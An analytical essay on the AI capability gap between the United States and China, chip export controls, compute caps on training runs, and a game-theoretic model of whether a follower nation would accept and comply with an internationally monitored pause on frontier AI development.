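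Cyber operations include both threshold goals and open-ended ones. Reproducing a known software vulnerability is a threshold, and a follower that crosses it has most of what it needs. There is no obvious maximum to how many targets an attacker can handle, how fast it can work or how well it can adapt to a defender. A military would be taking a real risk if it accepted a lasting gap in which a rival's systems could complete tasks 1.43 times as long as its own could, even if both sides' systems had nearly equal test scores.

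Governments have to combine these measures. An official worried about biological weapons might care mainly about when followers reach a dangerous threshold, in which case restricting their compute only delays the danger. An official worried about trade might instead look at whose models other countries use. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thinks the spread of cheap Chinese models through developing countries may matter as much as who builds the most powerful one, according to ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that Washington focuses too much on benchmark parity and should look instead at total computing capacity, which determines how much AI work an economy can do.

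In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and judging from policy, the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". That makes flat returns less useful as a basis for agreement, because a follower might accept a small gap as harmless while the leader might see the same gap as dangerously small and refuse to slow down.

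### Measured gaps in 2025 and 2026

Published measurements mix the lag in months with the capability gap in points, and the two don't always move together. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones on its Capabilities Index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. For open-weight models, which include most of the best Chinese ones, Epoch AI put the lag behind the frontier at about three months, or 7 points, in late 2025. In May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months, or 8 points. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

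Epoch AI's two estimates of the gap, four months and 8 points, are hard to reconcile. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The mismatch arises partly because scores jump when developers release new models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a follower's score seldom matches an earlier leader's exactly. The estimated lag therefore depends on whether an analyst compares that score with the nearest frontier model above it, the nearest one below it, or a smooth line through all the frontier models.

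These comparisons are sensitive to dates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 20 April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Kimi was then about 6 points behind the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points. That change is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi runs from 148 to 159, which overlaps with the interval of 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

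A follower can also be only a few months behind the leaders and still be well below them in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the frontier had reached 60, so a follower that looked only at the lag in months would underestimate the gap.

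The newest figures suggest that the gap between America and China is not closing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives late-November Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis has changed its method since June, so this 18-point gap isn't comparable with the June gap, which was half as large. Ahmed also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, and reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

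Older scores suggest that Europe is further behind. In May 2025, France's Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's o3 was at 147 and an updated DeepSeek-R1 reached 142. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed Mistral's score in September 2024, so the lag was about eight months. Mistral's score has a wide interval, from 125 to 136, and the comparison is a year and a half old, so the gap may have changed.

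Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or at least to similar problems. Some of the difference could also come from how the models are hosted, because people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside services that may run them badly. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, compared with four on the general index.

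The gap looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put China's performance shortfall at 10–15% over the previous twelve months, 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. A month later, Kimi was 28% below Claude in the Artificial Analysis scores that Ahmed reports.

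These percentages may have fallen because followers caught up, but the gap on a bounded measure would fall in much the same way even if they hadn't. In the worked example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute scores about 12% below the leader at the lower level of compute and 3% below at the higher one, although the ratio of compute is the same. A diplomat who took that fall as evidence that a standstill no longer mattered could be mistaking the effect of the test's ceiling for real catching-up.

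Leaderboards avoid that ceiling, at least in principle. On LM Arena, users see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. Raman and colleagues tracked these ratings in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing doesn't come only from companies releasing many similar models.

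This is the best evidence for convergence among the measurements, since Elo ratings have no fixed maximum. But comparing the 50th-ranked models of 2024 and 2026 doesn't track one model's improvement, and a field with more entrants will usually have more of them near the top. Also, when two answers both satisfy users, they vote on taste, so the ratings converge even if one model could do a week's work and the other only a day's. Epoch AI's index, which adds harder tests as models improve, shows no comparable narrowing.

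### Flat returns, copying and better algorithms

The gap between leaders and followers can close for reasons other than flat returns, such as followers copying the leader. If flat returns were the cause, the leader's own scores would level off. The gap in points would shrink, but the followers' lag in months might not, because each remaining point would take longer to gain. Copying would reduce both the gap and the lag while the leader kept advancing.

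Epoch AI's figures show the frontier still rising, with the best open-weight models staying 7 or 8 points behind. Any narrowing of the gap on LM Arena or on percentage measures therefore happened while the leaders were still improving, so it isn't evidence of what a plateau would do.

Judging by individual models, the gap has little to do with raw compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi scored 148, slightly more than Grok 4, which xAI had released six and a half months earlier and trained with about 86 times as much compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used about eleven times as much compute as Kimi and scored only 2 points more. Both American compute figures are speculative, but the one for Grok is unlikely to be wrong by enough to remove the difference.

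Algorithmic progress of 2.8-fold a year would account for less than a twofold saving in compute over those six and a half months, so the rest must have other causes. xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than its rivals. Moonshot may have done more with the later stages of training, or learned from models other companies had already released. A gap that closes for these reasons would close whether or not returns to scale were flat.

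ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to measure how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones. It calls this advantage "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. Drafting includes distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Followers also adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, train on the same specialised datasets and tasks at lower cost, and learn from researchers' blog posts and espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

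A rough check gives a similar answer. 80,000 Hours puts America's total AI computing power at about 16 times China's. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, as in the standstill example, a sixteenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of about a year. The observed lag is roughly half that. Total capacity isn't the same as training compute, and ChinaTalk's scenario would also remove some of the shared algorithms that the calculation assumes, so the agreement may be partly luck. Even so, the check suggests that compute still gives the leader a substantial advantage, which followers partly cancel by learning from the leader.

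The history of open-weight models also fits this account. Ihle (2025), in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, found that it took more than a year for an open model, the largest Llama 3, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, although it didn't fully catch up. By then, OpenAI had shown that long chains of reasoning worked, which helps a competitor decide where to spend its money.

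Raman and colleagues find that when a developer releases a new model, it tends to improve most in the categories where the developer was furthest behind the best rival. Each additional 10 points of gap is associated with about 4.8 points more improvement. This holds after they allow for a developer's overall strength, and random noise in the ratings doesn't seem to explain it. In their theory, convergence comes from diminishing returns combined with competition, because a developer that is behind has easier improvements left to make. But copying a rival's best methods would produce much the same pattern, and they don't claim to have found the cause.

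Flat returns would help a follower even if it had to work alone, whereas learning from the leader helps only while the leader keeps producing something worth learning from. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from if American ones slowed down or held back their models, so the United States could keep much of its lead. A cap that binds only the leader could therefore slow the follower as well, long before the follower's own training runs approached the limit.

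## Advantages that a cap on training runs leaves untouched

A cap on training runs doesn't restrict the leader's other advantages. Even if a follower reaches a uniform ceiling, so that both train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the leader may still have ten times as many chips for everything else, as well as unpublished methods, older models, more customers and more money.

### Chips for customers and experiments

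According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Of two developers with equally good models, the one with more chips can therefore run many more copies. RAND compares the copies to employees. With ten times the compute, a country can put about ten times as many copies to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. The leader can also let each copy work longer on a hard problem, which often improves a reasoning model's answer.

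Developers also need chips for experiments. They try out new ideas on small training runs, well below any likely cap, and keep what works. A leader with ten times the chips can try ten times as many ideas, though it probably won't find ten times as many good ones. The cap may even add to this advantage, because a leader that can't train a larger model next year has more chips to spare for experiments.

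RAND's figures from May 2025 gave the United States 77% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 12%. Epoch AI has since used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where AI chips ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The lower American figure doesn't show a decline, because the two estimates use different methods. The American share of new compute has grown. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives Epoch AI's yearly figures as 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18%. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, attributes the difference to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips.

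Epoch AI's totals put the American advantage at about 7 to 1. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) put it higher in April, between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and 80,000 Hours' more recent figure is 16 to 1. The 16 to 1 figure may describe something narrower, since *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the same ratio from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, as an advantage in training compute.

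China's total is uncertain because much of it is hidden. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute. Epoch AI leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which is harder to count and was generally legal. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If Epoch AI's 10% share excludes that quarter, Chinese companies can use about 13% of the world's AI compute, and the American advantage is still more than 5 to 1.

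### Export controls in late 2026

Chinese developers can't fix this shortage just by buying more chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. A month later the Commerce Department began judging export applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing and a rule that shipments to China can't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

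By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, about a quarter of the number requested. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) takes these figures from a congressional report, which lists 150,000 of the chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. But many of the approved chips never reached a Chinese data centre. Beijing wants its companies to use domestic processors and has limited imports, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

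Washington and Nvidia then tightened supply again in November. On the 16th the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to the computing power of more than about 750 H100s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. On the 17th Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping even its licensed chips to China. American rules already barred its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the 20th that he saw no need for further limits on older chips.

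The controls have gaps. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. RAND reports an earlier and much bigger failure, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, through a front company. Together, the dies provided roughly as much computing power as a million H100s.

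Huawei can't replace Nvidia soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Even this depends partly on stockpiled and smuggled parts. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that 3 million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

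Washington might not lift its export controls even if both sides accepted a cap. Many Americans who favour slowing down think the controls are what would make a slowdown safe. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace themselves. Phillips-Robins and Tan would allow more exports, but only enough to hold the American advantage in total compute at around 8 or 9 to 1. Congressman John Moolenaar would stop sales whenever that advantage fell below 10 to 1. If both sides also had the same cap on training runs, either policy would limit the follower's compute for everything else to a fraction of America's, and Washington alone would choose the fraction.

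### Whether a follower can reach the ceiling

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 320,000 H100s for ninety days. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, so the same run would take about a year there, or longer if Huawei's less mature software uses the chips less efficiently. Epoch AI projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, which is growth of about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, the follower in the earlier example needed 5.7 years to reach the ceiling, while a smaller firm that can't get chips would never reach it.

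China as a whole could get there much sooner by pooling its chips. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of its total, it had about 2 million at the end of 2025, and the run would need only a sixth of them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China only has to give one laboratory enough chips to match the largest American runs, not match America's total. CSIS expects this strategy to fail eventually, because a frontier run may need millions of chips by 2030, but a ceiling would stop that requirement from rising. A uniform ceiling would therefore help a large follower that can concentrate its resources, even with export controls in place.

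A cap on training runs would help trailing developers with the final training run and little else. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. At that proportion, a developer that trains one model at the cap each year would need about 800,000 H100s running all year for research, which is two-fifths of China's estimated stock. Other Chinese developers and all their customers would have to share the rest.

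### Methods and models the leader already has

Unpublished algorithms let a leader get more capability from the same amount of compute. The size of this advantage depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the leader's methods are six months ahead, a follower would need 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match the leader's 10²⁷ FLOP run at the slow rate, and 7.7 × 10²⁷ at the fast one. A cap would give the leader more reason to keep its methods secret, since it could no longer stay ahead by training larger models.

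If the ceiling is below the frontier, or regulators lower it later, the leader also keeps the larger models it has already trained. Regulators could require it to delete them, but Barnett points out that nobody knows how to verify deletion. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Ordinary training also puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and a developer could hide a copy more easily than a thief could steal one. Inspectors could instead monitor what the leader runs, but they would have to cover even small clusters, which is much harder than detecting large training runs.

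The owner of an old model can also distil it into a smaller one that complies with the cap, or use it to grade the smaller model's attempts. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits further training of the old model, so inspectors examining the data for a new run would have to check separately for distillation or grading by the old model.

Training after pretraining is similarly hard to count, because the model's attempts in reinforcement learning are themselves inference. If a cap counts only pretraining, or treats each later stage as a separate run, a leader with spare chips can keep improving a model that has already used its full allowance. The gains could be very large, since a cap that excluded this later training would hardly have slowed OpenAI during the years when its base models barely improved. Followers could use the same loophole, but with fewer chips.

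### Revenue, users and automated research

Revenue pays for chips and researchers with or without a cap. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for China's major players. That ratio, about 7.5 to 1, is close to Epoch AI's ratio for compute. If their models were equally good, Chinese developers might win more customers, but they would need enough chips to serve them.

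Users' corrections and abandoned tasks also show a developer where its model fails, and the developer can turn some of those failures into training problems. 80,000 Hours puts ByteDance's chatbot at about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. A developer that gives away its weights gets even less of this information, because other companies can run the model without paying fees or sharing records of use. It is hard to tell how much these records are worth, but they can't be indispensable, because followers have improved quickly with far fewer users.

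AI systems that do AI research could matter more than any of this. A training cap wouldn't stop a capable model from finding better algorithms, because it would need only chips to run on and to test its ideas. OpenAI estimates that its agents already complete almost half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Suppose such agents raised the leader's algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold a year while the follower stayed at threefold. Under identical caps, the leader would have a tenfold advantage in effective compute after 2.1 years, the same advantage a standstill would have preserved from the start. The tripling is hypothetical, and nobody knows how far research can speed up before good ideas or time for experiments run short. But the advantage would compound, and the developer with the most chips would be best placed to use it.

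### Algorithmic progress under a fixed line

Models can become more capable under a fixed FLOP cap because algorithms keep improving, so rivals compete through research instead of the size of their training runs. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher and analyses much the same plan, warns that developers could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model legally, within the cap, and that they could later train one on clusters too small for inspectors to find, or in the extreme case on a single consumer chip.

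Regulators can respond by lowering the cap. To keep the best permitted model no better than today's, they would have to divide the cap each year by that year's algorithmic gain. If the cap starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, the two ends of Barnett's range lead to very different caps.

| Years after signing | Limit if algorithms improve threefold a year | Limit if they improve sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
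| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

At the slow rate, only large data centres could approach the limit even after three years. At the fast rate, it would be below 10²² FLOP by then, the threshold under which Scher and colleagues would let anyone train without permission.

A falling ceiling could let followers catch up with the leader sooner. Take the follower that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and increases its compute 1.5-fold a year. If the ceiling falls threefold a year, the follower reaches it after about a year and a half, at 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 5.7 years under a fixed ceiling. From then on, it can train any model the leader is allowed to train, and its newest model should be about as good as the leader's best old one. But the follower catches up only if both have the same algorithms. A leader with secret methods would still build better models under the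 same limit, and regulators who knew only the published methods would set that limit too high.

The other response is to restrict research, which Barnett thinks governments would need to do if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. Inspectors might track researchers and interview them regularly. The relatively small number of people who can advance the frontier would make this easier, but those people could move to a country outside the agreement, and states may refuse to open classified programmes. Interviews would also achieve much less if AI systems were doing the research. A research ban would in effect stop followers from improving their methods.

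### How quickly these advantages fade

Methods seldom stay secret for long. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claims that each country soon picks up or steals most of the other's advances. At the slow rate of progress, the leader's run is worth 1.7 times the follower's if a method leaks after six months, but 1.3 times if it leaks after three. Researchers also carry methods with them. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more of them now stay there to work. Leaks may slow, however, if a cap makes leaders more secretive.

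Old models lose their value as well. If algorithms improved sixtyfold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about a year and a half. At threefold a year, that would take nearly six years. Followers that can't wait could train on the outputs of the leader's old model, if the leader still sells access to it.

Cheaper inference helps followers in absolute terms. If the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a country with a seventh of America's chips could do next year roughly what America does now. American costs would fall too, so America could still run seven times as much. That gap would stop mattering to a hospital that only needs its records summarised, but it would still matter to a laboratory that wants to run as many AI researchers as it can.

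The shortage may also be worse for inference than it appears from national shares of compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. Running a model depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips, and Huawei's greatest shortage is in memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, although it expects the difference to narrow to elevenfold in 2028.

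Having more chips is probably the slowest of these advantages to fade under present policy. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of AI compute at 11%, measured by electrical power, and assumes it will rise only to about 15% by 2031. But the leader's existing stock matters less than its share of new chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If Washington allowed large exports and Beijing let the chips in, China could close much of the gap within two years.

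## When a follower gains by accepting a cap

A follower that signs a cap will probably stay behind in chips, money and customers for years. Signing may still be better for it than refusing, which would mean a race that it might lose and that could end in catastrophe whoever wins. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a way to compare the two outcomes by modeling a leader and a follower that decide whether to pause frontier AI together, and whether to cheat if they do.

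### Plan A

Gan wrote the model to test Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI systems reach the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

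Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, calls joint regulation with China the "linchpin", because American analysts in the scenario expect China to carry on if the United States slows down alone. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, the part most likely to appeal to followers.

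Gan's version of the pause is stricter than most compute caps. It stops all work on capabilities, not just large training runs, although both sides continue safety research and their stocks of chips keep growing.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The follower in Gan's model advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader. The speed of its research depends on its compute and on how much its current models help. Gan calls the copying diffusion (ChinaTalk calls it drafting) and assumes that it closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month.

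Diffusion is therefore fast when the follower is far behind and stops when the two draw level. If the leader halts, the follower covers the first part of the gap quickly and the last part slowly, because by then it has little left to copy. In the simplest version, where own research proceeds at a constant speed a, the gap is G₀ and diffusion closes a fraction δ of it each month, the time to catch up is

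T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its lag was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀), and the catch-up time is that lag multiplied by (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) ÷ u. For a follower that learned nothing from the leader, this factor is 1, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. When u is 3.9, the factor is 2, and the same lag takes twelve months to close.

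The twelve months are an input to the model. Gan took them from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts America's lead at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. He then worked backwards to find how much diffusion would make those numbers fit. Diffusion has to supply about 80% of the follower's progress if the lag is six months, 94% if it is four and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured the share directly, though ChinaTalk's estimate that China's lag would roughly double without drafting also suggests that it is large.

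Gan's follower may be weaker on its own than China is. At the same level of capability, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so this pace corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. If China has a sixteenth of America's compute, about 6%, its pace would be 25% by the same rule. In a similar case that Gan includes, with a pace of 27% and the same six-month lag, the follower catches up in 9.1 months. National totals are a rough guide to what one laboratory can use, but on these figures twelve months looks generous.

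### What each side gains from a pause

Gan then uses the model to examine whether the two governments would want the pause. Each values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. Strategic control is roughly the power that comes from having the stronger AI, and Gan splits it equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

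| What happens | Calculation for the follower | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: the follower advances in secret and the leader does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: the follower pauses while the leader advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Without inspections, both governments race and each gets 1.0, when each could have had 2.5 by cooperating. Each government's gain of 1.5 from cooperation consists of 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs.

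Inspections make the pause possible if a cheat expects to lose enough when caught. A follower that breaks out hopes for 3.2, but if inspectors find out within twelve months, before it has caught up, the leader restarts and the follower gets the 1.0 of a race. Gan measures monitoring by how many findings a month it would produce if someone were cheating. To deter the follower, the rate must be at least

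ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ 12 ≈ 0.032

At that rate, inspectors would catch cheating in time in only 32% of cases. That chance of being caught removes the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two-thirds of the time.

Monitoring also costs each side 27 per unit in Gan's model, so neither will agree to more than 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month. The pause passes his test because each side gains more from cooperation than it spends on deterrence. The leader's threat to race must also be believable, and it is, because the leader's payoff is 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it lets the follower get away with a violation.

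All of these inputs are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and that both sides might still race when the test is passed. He also assumes that a leader that temporarily loses its lead will lose its strategic position. In his own simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first. So the model can't show whether China would sign Plan A. It is better for identifying which changes in the terms would switch the result from signing to refusing.

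### The clock

Time is one of those changes, because chips accumulate during the pause and a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. Gan's twelve-month window for catching a cheat shrinks to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. A shorter window requires more intensive inspections, and at his prices the pause is worth the cost only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The window falls below that at month 18.9, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. For the follower with a pace of 27%, the pause stops being worth the cost at month 8.

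Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, but Gan's agreement would last until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring were halved. It would last until month 25.5 if the follower had to match the leader's safety research, which makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. The AI Futures Project worries about the same build-up of idle compute, which it calls "dry tinder", and proposes a scheme of mutually assured compute destruction. A simpler remedy would be to freeze each country's stock of chips as well. That would stop the build-up, but it would also lock in the follower's hardware disadvantage.

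### When the cap gives a smaller share than the race

In Gan's model, the follower gets half of the control under a pause and half in a race. The dispute over caps is mostly about whether those shares are right. A follower that is catching up may expect more from a race than from a pause. The figures in the rest of this passage come from putting different shares into Gan's formulas and do not appear in his paper.

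Suppose a race would give the follower half the control but the cap fixes its share at 0.3. The follower's payoff from cooperating is now 0.9 × (1 + 0.3 × 4) − 0.2 = 1.78, and its gain over racing falls from 1.5 to 0.78. Its payoff from breaking out is still 3.2, so the temptation to break out is much larger. Inspectors would have to produce 0.086 findings a month to deter it, enough to catch a cheat in time in about 65% of cases. The follower would accept at most 0.029 findings a month, so it refuses the cap.

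The follower would still prefer this cap to a race if compliance were free. The deal fails because ensuring its compliance would cost the follower 2.3, three times what it gains. The leader could not rescue the deal just by paying for the inspectors, because the two sides' monitoring costs total about 4.7 and their combined gain is only 3.0. For the deal to work, monitoring would have to cost a third of what Gan assumes, or the follower would have to gain more from complying, through a larger share or through compensation that ends if it cheats.

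The same split removes the leader's incentive to break out, because with 0.7 of the control it gets 3.22 by complying and 3.2 by breaking out. Inspectors would therefore be needed almost entirely to watch the follower, which probably wouldn't help persuade Beijing to accept the agreement.

What the follower expects from a race matters as much as what the cap offers.

| Share under the cap | Share in a race | Gain from the cap | Monitoring needed to deter the follower | Most it would pay for | Result |
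|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.032 | 0.056 | accepts |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.055 | 0.042 | refuses |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.086 | 0.029 | refuses |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 0.045 | 0.056 | accepts |

A follower would reject a cap that gives it 0.4 if it expects to draw level in a race, but welcome the cap if it expects to fall further behind. One official might oppose the cap because he thinks Huawei will solve its memory shortage, while another in the same ministry supports it because she thinks the lag will grow to nine months. The follower doesn't need full compensation for the control it gives up, because a cap makes it more likely to survive to use what it keeps. In these formulas, a tenth of the control is worth 0.36 under a cap and 0.24 in a race.

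Policies meant to hold a follower back can also make it more willing to accept a cap. In an essay on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic urges democracies not to make it easier for China to catch up. If export controls and better security keep China behind, it can expect less from a race, so even an unequal cap looks better. But if the follower would get less than a third of the control in a race, it would do worse by racing than by waiting, so it would no longer respond to a breakout by the leader. A leader that still stood to gain from cheating could then cheat without fear of a response, and the follower would have no good reason to trust the agreement.

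Some caps would move control towards the follower, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might. If a race would leave the follower with 0.35 of control, a cap that gave it half would raise its gain to 1.86. The leader would gain 1.14, which at the start of the pause is just enough to cover the monitoring that deters both of them. So a leader that gave the risk of catastrophe as much weight as it has in Gan's numbers could accept losing some of its lead.

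### What flat returns change

Gan's formulas show two opposing ways a scaling plateau could matter, although he does not model one. Winning would be worth less, but racing would probably also be less dangerous, because it would be less likely to produce a system that nobody can control.

Suppose the cap is still unequal, at 0.3 against 0.5, but the value of control falls from 4 to 1. The follower now gets 0.8 from breaking out and 0.97 from complying, so it complies even without inspectors. The hopeful case for a cap during a plateau is that a follower may accept a smaller share when control is worth little.

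It is also an extreme case. With control worth 1, the payoff is 0.1 for racing and 0.6 for waiting, so Gan's ordering no longer holds and neither side would race even without a treaty. If governments and companies saw AI this way, they would already have stopped spending on larger training runs, but in 2026 they were spending more than ever.

A more moderate plateau could make matters worse. If control is worth 2, the follower gets 1.6 from breaking out and 1.24 from complying, so it wants to cheat. The leader gets 0.4 from racing in response and 0.6 from doing nothing, so it doesn't respond. Better inspections can't help, because the leader would do nothing even if they caught the follower cheating. The same problem arises whenever control is worth between about 1.3 and 2.7, which is enough for the follower to cheat but not enough for the leader to enter a dangerous race to regain control.

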